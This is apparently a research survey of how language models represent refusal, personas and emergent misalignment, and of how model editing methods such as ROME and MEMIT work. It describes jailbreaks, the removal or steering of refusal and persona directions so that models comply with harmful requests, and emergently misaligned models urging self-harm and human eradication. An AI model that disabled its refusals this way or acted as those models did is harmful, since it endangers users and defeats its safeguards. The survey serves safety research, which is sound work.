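Researchers usually compute a refusal direction from harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers, so the prompts don't separate harmfulness from refusal. The two can be separated when the model makes a mistake, either answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such mistakes to argue that models represent the two separately.

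Zhao and colleagues compared activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that the chat format adds. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for requests that the model accepts. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. So the activations seem to reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and the model's decision a few tokens later.

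*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also considers the alternative explanation that activations at the second position might still represent harmfulness, and that the model refuses a harmless request because it misclassifies the request as harmful.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not, which reverses the usual link between harm and refusing words. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". The same direction makes the model refuse in an ordinary prompt, so it can't merely promote refusing words. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". In an example on their slides, adding the refusal direction changed the answer about a request to make a bomb from "Certainly" to "No".

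This test is much better evidence for a separation than the angle between the two directions. The two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but the researchers computed them at different token positions, where activations may differ for many other reasons.

The separation helps explain some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. For some of them, the harmfulness signal stayed strong while the refusal signal was weak, so the model apparently represented the request as harmful but answered anyway. A detector based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal identified 75% of jailbreak prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

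Even when a model represents a request as harmful, its decision to refuse may depend on only part of what it represents about the request. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this in OLMo-3-7B by swapping parts of the activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs and measuring how far the model's response followed the swap. The smallest swap covered a single harm direction, and larger ones covered more of a three-dimensional space that represents moral content, built from moral stories, fables and ethical judgements.

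As the swaps grew, OLMo-3's moral judgements followed them more closely, but refusal responded no more to the larger swaps than to the harm direction alone. About three quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the moral space. OLMo-3 therefore seems to refuse because of a narrow harm signal, without using most of the moral content it represents. This may not hold for other models, since Llama-3.1-8B appeared to use broader moral content and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear.

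Reblitz-Richardson also found that activations at the last token before the reply vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in all four models tested, far fewer than at ordinary text positions. This limits what angles measured there can show. In OLMo-3, for example, unrelated directions had cosines of up to about 0.4 at that token in calibration tests.

### One direction or several?

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than safety, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something the model can't do, like describing how its lunch tasted. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Safety refusals formed one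 cluster, and refusals over missing information or abilities formed another.

Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Stronger steering made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for missing details. Joad and colleagues describe the shared effect as a single control knob.

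Removing the safety direction, by contrast, largely eliminated refusals of unsafe requests, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reduced refusals in every category.

Simple geometry can account for both results. Suppose each direction has length 1 and consists of a part common to all of them plus a part of its own, and the separate parts are perpendicular to one another. If any two directions have a cosine of 0.5, the common part has length √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Steering along any of them then pushes the activations substantially along the common part. But removing one direction leaves most of any other, a remainder of length √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87.

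This picture is idealised, but it fits the results of Joad and colleagues, who used a sparse autoencoder and found a core of features that many kinds of refusal share, along with a longer list specific to a topic or style. On this reading, the direction that Arditi and colleagues found contains much of the common core, and they tested it on the kind of refusal it fits best.

The kinds of refusal may also depend on different layers. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared how Gemma-2-9B refuses harmful requests with how it refuses to reveal information about itself, such as its hidden instructions. At layer 20, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart. The model initially refused 100% of both kinds of request. Switching off 250 features linked to harmful content lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests to 55% but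 did not change the rate for requests about the model. Switching off 250 features linked to self-reference lowered the rate to 35% for requests about the model and to 95% for harmful requests.

Khindkar and Povarova repeated the test at three depths and scored the model's compliance from 0 to 5. Switching off the harmful-content features had almost no effect on compliance with harmful requests at layer 9 (+0.05), but raised it at layers 20 (+0.85) and 31 (+0.75). Switching off the self-reference features raised compliance on questions about the model by 0.35 at layer 9 and by 0.20 at layers 20 and 31. They take the different patterns across layers as a sign of two mechanisms.

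Only the first profile is well supported. Each test used 10 to 20 prompts, and at layer 20 the interval around the self-reference effect ran from −0.15 to +0.55, so the true effect could be zero. In many of the cases where a refusal disappeared, the model evaded the question instead and still disclosed little.

At layer 31, the harmful-content features affected both kinds of request, and switching them off changed the wording of refusals. Instead of "I cannot provide instructions", the model might warn that a request was dangerous. This suggests that late layers help shape how a refusal is worded, but earlier layers also carry information about wording. Adding the harmful-content direction at layer 20 to questions about the model itself raised the rate of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, though the model usually still refused. With random directions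 of the same size, the rate was about 1 to 2.

### "I don't know" and "I won't"

A model can refuse a request because it has no answer or because it shouldn't give one, and the two kinds of refusal often begin alike. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares them using 213 matched sets of four prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something invented or otherwise unanswerable, and another makes a similar request about a real but sensitive target. The other two are minimally changed versions that a model should answer. For example, the prompts might ask for the phone number of an invented person, a private individual or a public office.

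The researchers tested instruction-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with a copy of each that they trained further on both kinds of refusal. They computed one direction for each kind by comparing the refused prompts with their answerable versions. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, which was between a quarter and half of the way through the network.

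Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the line midway between them. This follows from the angle between the directions, so it isn't further evidence of a shared mechanism. Two directions with cosine s always have a projection of √((1 + s)/2) on their midline, which is about 0.94 when s is 0.75.

Probes showed that the overlap is uneven. A probe trained to detect safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers infer that safety refusals rely more on the common component. The second probe may also have learned to detect invented names, which would not help with requests about real people. Its accuracy of about 95% on knowledge refusals is consistent with such an easy cue.

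Knowledge refusals and safety refusals differed markedly only in the last layers. Son and colleagues took the part of the final-layer knowledge direction that safety refusals do not share, and measured both kinds of refusal along it throughout the network. Both stayed close to zero for most of the network and then moved in opposite directions. Converted to words, the direction common to both kinds favoured "sorry" and "regret", while the contrast between them separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

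The signs are opposite at the end because of how the researchers defined the measure, so the evidence is how late the separation appears. But activation vectors tend to grow longer with depth, which could make a constant difference look as if it emerged late. A head ablation gives some independent support. Switching off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the difference reduced it much more than switching off random heads did.

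Son and colleagues call the process "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model commits to declining before it settles on the grounds. This fits the control knob that Joad and colleagues describe, but it can't fully describe the order of events. The model must already have detected an unknown name or a harmful aim to decline at all, and the probes performed unevenly from the early layers onwards.

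### When a persona blocks refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, argue that a persona can still stop a model from refusing after a refusal signal has formed by the middle layers. They computed a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting the models' activations under instructions to comply and under opposite instructions. Researchers have found directions for many other character traits in the same way. Zhong and Li then added the compliant direction at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful prompts.

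The refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. The persona and refusal directions were close to perpendicular, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the persona did not simply reverse the refusal direction. The persona also did not make the models reliably helpful to a malicious user. In Llama, 42% of the responses complied and 56% were degenerate, meaning incoherent or only partly responsive.

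Adding the refusal direction at an early layer as well did not restore refusals, and Llama's refusal rate stayed at 2.6%. Adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8%, and adding it at both 22 and 24 raised it to 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes the refusal before the persona prevents its expression. But the early addition may have failed for another reason. Llama's responses in that condition mostly counted as compliant but contained almost no harmful information, and the researchers suspect that the intervention caused a separate kind of failure.

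The researchers consider their strongest evidence to be the effect of removing the persona direction after adding it, but this experiment would probably have given the same pattern wherever they had added the persona. In Llama, they added it at layer 20. Removing it at that layer restored the refusal rate to 96.8%, because this cancelled the addition before any later layer could respond. Removing it at layer 18 had almost no effect, because the persona had not yet been added. Removing a random direction at layer 22 left the refusal rate at 1.6%.

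Removing the persona direction at layer 22 restored Llama's refusal rate to 85.9%, but removing it at layer 24 restored it only to 49.8%, so most of the persona's effect came through layers after 22. An intervention can therefore still block refusal about two thirds of the way through the network. This doesn't show that personas normally determine whether Llama refuses, because the researchers added the direction artificially and at a strength that often made the output incoherent.

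### Recognise, decide, express

The experiments support a sequence in which a model detects a reason to decline, selects refusal, and then generates the wording. The first two steps are easier to separate by token position than by layer. In the middle layers, Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's request and the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. The order therefore comes mainly from attention carrying information from the request to later tokens, and the two steps can use many of the same layers.

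The decision to refuse is probably not made at a single site. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a study of refusals of harmless requests, found that many attention heads in the late layers contributed to the final decision and that almost none was a bottleneck on its own. In a Llama model, steering only the most influential layer, layer 30, worked less well than steering several middle and late layers together. This fits the broad band that Foo and Lee found, and it means that deciding to refuse overlaps with expressing the refusal. A late layer may strengthen the decision while also selecting the words.

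The evidence is weakest for a separate step in which the model expresses the refusal. Late layers influence the wording of a refusal and the reasons given for it, and Zhong and Li could block refusal there, but the middle layers already contain some information about wording.

The sequence also comes mostly from models that answer without first reasoning in writing. Reblitz-Richardson included one model that does reason first, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B, and found that its reasoning could change its decision from complying to refusing or the reverse. In such a model, the decision can't be final at the last token of the prompt.

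## Where do character traits and broad misalignment sit?

A refusal often shows in the first word of an answer, but a trait such as flattery, malice or humour can run through the whole answer, so researchers look for these traits by averaging a model's activations over entire responses. They have found directions this way that strengthen or weaken many traits, and in two much-studied small models the directions work best at particular layers. It is less clear whether the weights in those layers store the traits.

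### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering direction for a character trait. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) described a largely automatic way to compute one, and *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adopted the method and set it out step by step. A language model takes a description of the trait and writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), 40 questions and a scoring guide. In one pair for humour, the first prompt tells the model to answer like a stand-up comedian and the second like a professional assistant.

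The model under study answers half of the questions under every system prompt, giving 200 responses. The researchers average the activations over all the tokens in each response. They then compute the vector like any other steering direction, from the difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt.

The other 20 questions are for testing. The vector steers the model as it answers them, and a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait.

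Chen, Arditi and colleagues computed vectors for seven traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They focused on evil, sycophancy (pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy) and hallucination (making up facts), and also tried optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. They tested every fourth layer to find the best one. According to *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), the best layer was 20 of 28 in Qwen (16 for hallucination) and 16 of 32 in Llama.

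Feng and colleagues steered the same Qwen model at five layers towards ten traits, the opposite poles of the Big Five personality dimensions.

| Steered layer | Average score over the ten traits |
|---|---|
| None | 49.4 |
| 5 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 53.0 |
| 15 | 56.9 |
| 20 | 71.4 |
| 25 | 56.7 |

Of the five layers tested, layer 20 was the best for eight traits. Carelessness accounts for more than a third of the average gain at that layer. Its score rose from 2.8 to 84.4 there but stayed below 18 at the other four. Steering did little for dependability, which was already near its ceiling, or for self-interest, which safety training probably discourages. The peak could be a few layers away from 20, since the sweep skipped the layers in between. The sweep also used the same coefficient at every layer, which may not have an equally strong effect at each one.

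### Steering during training

Persona vectors can also predict how fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, will change its character. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that this is plausible because fine-tuning can have the effect of adding a constant vector to the residual stream. If that vector lies along a persona vector, the result is the same as steering, so a dataset that moves activations along the sycophancy vector should produce a more sycophantic model. However, several persona vectors tend to shift together during fine-tuning, so the predictions do not cleanly distinguish one trait from another.

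This reasoning suggests a remedy called preventative steering, in which the experimenter adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. While the vector is present, the model can fit the data without changing its weights to produce the trait.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, compared steering during training with steering after it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts that postdate its training data, each phrased 20 ways. Learning new facts can make a model hallucinate more, stating things it has no basis for. Without steering, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. When steering was just strong enough to return hallucination to its original level, accuracy was 37% with steering after training and 79% with steering during training.

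Steering after training also lowered MMLU scores substantially, while steering during training left them almost unchanged, even when the fine-tuning data were harmless. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer in these experiments, so the results favour steering during training but don't show which layers to steer.

MMLU is a poor measure of the damage steering does. When Izawa and colleagues steered at a single layer, MMLU scores changed by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths that turned the model's text into nonsense. In one example, they strengthened humour in a Qwen model that was already joking about how to recycle household items. The coherence of its answer fell from 78 out of 100 to 46 at a steering coefficient of 1, and to 11 at 1.5.

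*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) measured coherence as well as MMLU in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Both held up under steering during training, but the models often kept the unwanted trait. Without steering, models fine-tuned on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination scored 89% to 100% for the trait. With the strongest preventative steering, they still scored 28% to 76% for sycophancy and 70% to 95% for hallucination. Tang and colleagues might have suppressed the traits less than Chen and Arditi did because they steered at only one layer or because their data taught the trait directly. The steering also changed how often the models refused harmful requests, which MMLU and coherence scores would not have shown.

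Tang and colleagues' results can't show whether steering works better during or after training. Steering after training brought the traits below 6%, but the team applied it to the original models, which had never learned the traits from the fine-tuning data.

### The attention heads that carry a persona

To find the components that produce the persona direction, Izawa and colleagues computed a separate persona vector from the output of every attention part and every MLP, and tracked how the direction in the residual stream changed with depth. This direction shifted gradually in the early layers, turned sharply when the model added the attention output of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B or layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, and then stayed nearly constant to the end. Steering that attention output raised trait scores substantially, while steering MLP outputs had little effect. The exception was hallucination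 in Qwen, which responded most at layer 19.

They then scored each head in the layer by the dot product between its contribution to the persona vector and the contribution of the whole attention part. In each model, three heads scored highly for all six traits tested, including evil and humour.

To check that Qwen uses these heads on its own, Izawa and colleagues switched off high-scoring heads while using system prompts to give the model a persona. Trait scores fell sharply as they removed heads in layers 20, 15 and 19, in that order. Removing random heads caused no such fall. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable, so the heads seem to affect the model's manner much more than its knowledge.

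This is better evidence than steering provides that the model relies on the heads, but it doesn't show that the heads store a trait. The persona in this test came from the system prompt. Instructions there can reach the answer's tokens only through attention, so removing the heads may just have blocked the instruction. A trait acquired in training, such as a habit of flattering everyone, could depend on other weights.

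These layers may also carry more than personas. In Rana's experiments, answers to factual questions became readable at almost the same depths in these two models. Perhaps attention delivers many kinds of information there, using different heads for each kind.

Even if the heads store nothing, knowing about them improves steering. Izawa and colleagues measured the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, they reached 60.7 by steering the three heads and 17.8 by steering the residual stream at the end of the layer. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were the tests that made it more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate.

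This narrow location may be specific to the two smaller models. Izawa and colleagues found heads of this kind in several attention layers of Gemma-3-12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They suggest that larger models spread the function more widely, though these two also differ from the smaller models in design.

### Prompting and steering take different routes

A developer can make a model agreeable by prompting it or by steering its activations. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of giving Llama-3.1-8B a persona: a system prompt, the same kind of prompt plus five sample dialogues, and steering at layers 8 to 15. The two prompting methods produced activations with a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.92. The similarity between prompting and steering was only 0.11 to 0.20, and it was lowest at layers 21 to 23.

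The set-up explains part of this gap. Both prompting methods use a description of the persona, so they should produce similar activations. Steering also moved activations three to five times further from their normal values than prompting did. Adding a large enough steering vector makes any activation point mainly in that vector's direction, so weaker steering in the same direction might have given a higher cosine similarity.

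Steering strength alone doesn't easily explain the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues chose the strength that best matched prompting in how clearly personas showed in answers to everyday questions. At that strength, the model gave unsafe answers to 81.8% of harmful requests when steered towards a conscientious and agreeable persona, compared with 3.8% when prompted to adopt it, though not every model showed such a reversal.

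Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes a model's activations at each token. They had a model write a response under a prompt that called for some trait, processed the same response again without that prompt, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so it doesn't reproduce this pattern.

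They then trained an imitation of the prompt's effect,

h′ = h + αλ(h)z,

where z is a fixed direction and λ(h) sets the dose at each token from the activation itself. It outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks. So a single direction may capture much of what some prompts do, as long as its strength varies from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte caution that this does not hold for every instruction.

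Successful steering at layer 20 therefore shows that intervening there can control the trait, but not that the model normally produces the trait through a similar change at that layer. Concluding that the trait is stored there requires further evidence, such as an ablation that removes a trait the model acquired in training, when no prompt is inducing it.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's character unintentionally. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, recount that the model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. The spread from narrow to broad bad behaviour is called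 emergent misalignment, and researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and many other kinds of data.

Also in 2025, Turner and colleagues showed that a very small change to a model is enough. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, adds

(a · x)b

to the output of one weight matrix, leaving out a constant factor. Here x is the matrix's input, and a and b are the vectors that training adjusts. Whatever the input, the addition lies along b, and only its size and sign vary. The adapter therefore works much like steering with a variable dose, except that it sits in the weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment with one such adapter in Qwen2.5-14B.

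The adapter doesn't have to contain the malicious answers, which presumably draw on knowledge elsewhere in the network. Its position also doesn't show where ordinary fine-tuning would make the change. *Emergent misalignment on a budget* reports that an adapter on a single layer was also enough to cause misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Steering vectors derived from such adapters, each a single direction at one layer, reproduced only part of the misalignment.

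Different kinds of bad data seem to push a model in similar directions. Beckmann and Butlin cite 2025 work by Soligo and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned on bad medical advice had misalignment directions highly correlated with those of models fine-tuned on dangerous advice about extreme sports. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report that they could use the shared direction to control misaligned behaviour.

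A model can learn to give bad advice on only one topic if training includes a penalty for changing its output probabilities, and this narrow solution has its own direction. Without the penalty, training tends to produce general misalignment because it fits the training data better and more efficiently, and survives disturbances better. General misalignment also has more influence than the narrow solution on the model's predictions for ordinary pre-training text.

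Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used sparse autoencoders to compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They found several features for misaligned characters. One, which they call a toxic persona, controlled the misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changed the weights in similar directions, and that interpolating between models trained on two such tasks still produced harmful models.

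Other results suggest that the shared direction is only part of the explanation. *Geometric structure of emergent misalignment* describes exchanging steering vectors between two independently made sets of misaligned models. Vectors from one set were 57% to 64% effective in the other, but vectors from the second set were only 12% to 15% effective in the first. This difference would be hard to explain if both sets had exactly the same direction.

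Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed enough to reverse the resulting misalignment, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model became misaligned again in the third round. This is a reason to be cautious about Wang and colleagues' finding that a few hundred harmless examples restore good behaviour, although the experiments used different models and data.

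Rao and colleagues also tracked the adapter's vectors during training. Turner and colleagues had reported that such vectors turn suddenly as misalignment sets in. Rao and colleagues saw a sudden turn in the first phase but not in the later ones, although the model's behaviour changed in those too, so the turn is not a reliable sign of misalignment. The experiment doesn't test whether different datasets lead to a shared direction, because nearly all of it used one model and one kind of advice.

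### Do persona directions act as gates?

Beckmann and Butlin propose that a persona direction works as what they call a gateway feature. On this hypothesis, the weights already contain ways of producing helpful, malicious and many other kinds of answers. The model's position along the persona direction determines which of these it uses, before later layers work out a particular answer.

Their main evidence is emergent misalignment. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. When asked whom it would invite to dinner, the model then named Hitler. Training on file deletion can't plausibly have taught it to choose a villain's dinner guests, so it must already have been able to produce such answers. This is a strong argument that fine-tuning brought out existing abilities, but it doesn't show that a single direction selects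 them. Domingues and colleagues list two rival explanations, one based on the intentions or context that the training data imply and the other on properties of the training process.

A persona also seems to affect how a model evaluates tasks, not just how it words a finished answer. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study of a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. In the default assistant, activations along this direction were high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but under an evil persona they were high for phishing. If the persona changed only the wording, these activations should have stayed the same.

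Timing gives weaker support for a gate. Steering works best in a narrow band of layers around the middle and has almost no effect near the output. Beckmann and Butlin take this as a sign that the model has already chosen its path by then, but any signal that later layers need to process would fail if it arrived too late. A gate should also work when an experimenter sets it early, since the residual stream would carry the setting forward. Yet Feng and colleagues found almost no effect when they steered Qwen at layers 5 and 10. The early vectors may point the wrong way, because the persona direction in Qwen keeps shifting until layer 20. In that case the gate would form late, leaving only eight layers for the computation it is supposed to select.

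The model also seems to set the gate repeatedly during a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which Qwen3-32B had drifted into describing itself as conscious. They shifted the stored attention data for its earlier replies by about 15% along the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a language model all ten times after it. Attention apparently rebuilds the persona from earlier replies, which fits the role that Izawa and colleagues found for attention heads. While the model was reading the user's messages, its position along the same direction hardly depended on the persona in its replies.

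A single gate probably can't account for the differences between the characters a model can play. In a 2026 study that Beckmann and Butlin discuss, Lu and colleagues had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles and measured how their activations varied. The main dimension separated the default assistant from more fantastical characters, but accounting for 70% of the variation took 4 dimensions in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

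Emergent misalignment also varies in which bad behaviours it produces. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly in which behaviours had increased. The researchers trained each combination only once and calculated the overall rate from just eight questions, so chance may explain some of the differences. But Wang and colleagues had earlier found a similar contrast. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to make harmful recommendations. A shared direction could still make a model generally malicious, while changes specific to the training data affect which bad behaviours it shows.

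## Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Model editing changes some of a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, or a small set of facts, and otherwise behaves as before. The best-known methods use causal tracing to decide which weights to change, and they work well on single facts. But when researchers compared tracing results with editing results fact by fact, tracing was almost useless for choosing which layer to edit, though it was more useful for choosing the token position. The success of these edits is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that tracing finds where facts are stored.

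### Rewriting one entry in a memory

Meng and colleagues tested their account of factual recall with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes only W, the second matrix of a single MLP. W maps a subject's key k to the value Wk. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME replaces W with a matrix Ŵ that maps the Space Needle's key k\* to a new value v\* and changes the values for other keys as little as possible.

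Let Δ = Ŵ − W be the change, and let the columns of K be the other keys. The change in their values is ΔK, so the problem is to

minimize ‖ΔK‖² subject to Δk\* = r, where r = v\* − Wk\*.

The double bars stand for the sum of squared entries, and r is the gap between the new value and the old one. (Meng and colleagues minimize the error of the whole memory, which comes to the same thing if W already fits the old pairs as well as it can.) With a Lagrange multiplier Λ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives ΔC = Λk\*ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. Hence Δ = Λk\*ᵀC⁻¹, and the constraint requires Λ = r / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). The new matrix is

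Ŵ = W + r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The added part is "rank-one", meaning it is a column multiplied by a row. C describes which patterns are common among the keys, and ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by the inverse of C directs the change away from those patterns.

For a two-dimensional example, let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Suppose the key (1, 0) occurs four times among the old keys and (0, 1) occurs once, so C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The subject to edit has the key (1, 1), and its value should change from (1, 1) to (1, 6). Then r = (0, 5), C⁻¹k\* = (¼, 1) and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = 5/4. The formula adds (1, 4) to the second row of W and leaves the first unchanged, so the new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 5).

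The key (1, 1) now returns (1, 6), as required. The common key (1, 0) returns (1, 1), which is off by 1, and the rare key (0, 1) returns (0, 5), which is off by 4. Weighting each key by how often it occurs, the total squared error is 4 × 1² + 4² = 20. An edit that ignored C would add (2.5, 2.5) to the second row and produce a total squared error of 5 × 2.5² = 31.25.

Even the best edit usually changes the values of some other keys. The value of any other key x shifts by r multiplied by (k\*ᵀC⁻¹x) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), which is zero only if k\*ᵀC⁻¹x is zero.

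In a real model, the experimenter finds k\* by placing the subject after 50 short random texts and averaging the MLP's internal activations at the subject's last token. The experimenter then uses gradient descent to find v\*, an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". So v\* produces the new answer, but it need not resemble anything the model would have learned from text about a Space Needle in Paris.

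Meng and colleagues tested single edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For neighbouring subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle, it gave the right answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the edited prompts, but only 40.4% on neighbouring subjects.

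They also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token position. Edits worked best on reworded prompts when made at the subject's last token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18 of 48, close to where the average tracing effect was largest. They took this to confirm that the MLPs they had traced store the facts.

### From one fact to thousands

ROME doesn't scale. When researchers applied it repeatedly to GPT-J, it performed well for about ten edits and was deteriorating by 32. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a successor called MEMIT, which inserts many facts together. It drops the requirement that each new value be exact and minimizes the combined error on old and new facts:

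Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, R holds the gap for each, and C₀ is C multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old facts count. If C₀ = C in the two-dimensional case, the second row gains (5/9, 20/9), and the key (1, 1) returns about (1, 3.8) instead of (1, 6). The outputs for the old keys change less, but the edit closes only 5/9 of the gap.

MEMIT also spreads its changes over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first searches for a vector at layer 8 that produces the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the original vector and the new one, layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which closes the rest.

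After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, which took about seven and a half hours, the results were:

| Method | New answer preferred | Same, reworded prompts | Neighbours still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid MEMIT's compromise between new and old facts by allowing changes only in directions that the old keys don't use. These directions make up what is called the null space of the old keys. If K₀ holds those keys and P is the matrix that projects onto the unused directions, then ΔPK₀ = 0, and

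(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

The old keys return exactly what they did before, however large the change. In the two-dimensional case, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) use up both dimensions, so no edit is possible. If the memory held only (1, 0), an edit could add (0, 5) to the second row. That would send (1, 1) to (1, 6) and leave (1, 0) untouched. (The full method also penalizes large changes, so it would stop short of 6.)

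In practice, almost no directions are completely unused, so Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and treat the directions that these keys barely use as free. The protection is therefore approximate, and it doesn't extend to keys unlike those in the sample. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, made in batches of 100, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. The edited model's accuracy on neighbouring subjects still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

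### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

All of these methods choose which layers to edit based on average tracing results. Hase and colleagues asked whether a fact's own trace predicts where to edit it, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Many of these facts traced to layers that ROME and MEMIT don't normally edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits within the usual range still changed them.

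For each fact, the researchers measured the tracing effect at a layer, taking the largest effect at any token. They then edited the fact with ROME at that layer. They did this at layer 6, ROME's usual choice in GPT-J, and at eight others from layer 1 to layer 28, the last. Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieves:

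(p after − p before) / (1 − p before).

An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.90, for example, scores 0.89/0.99 ≈ 0.90.

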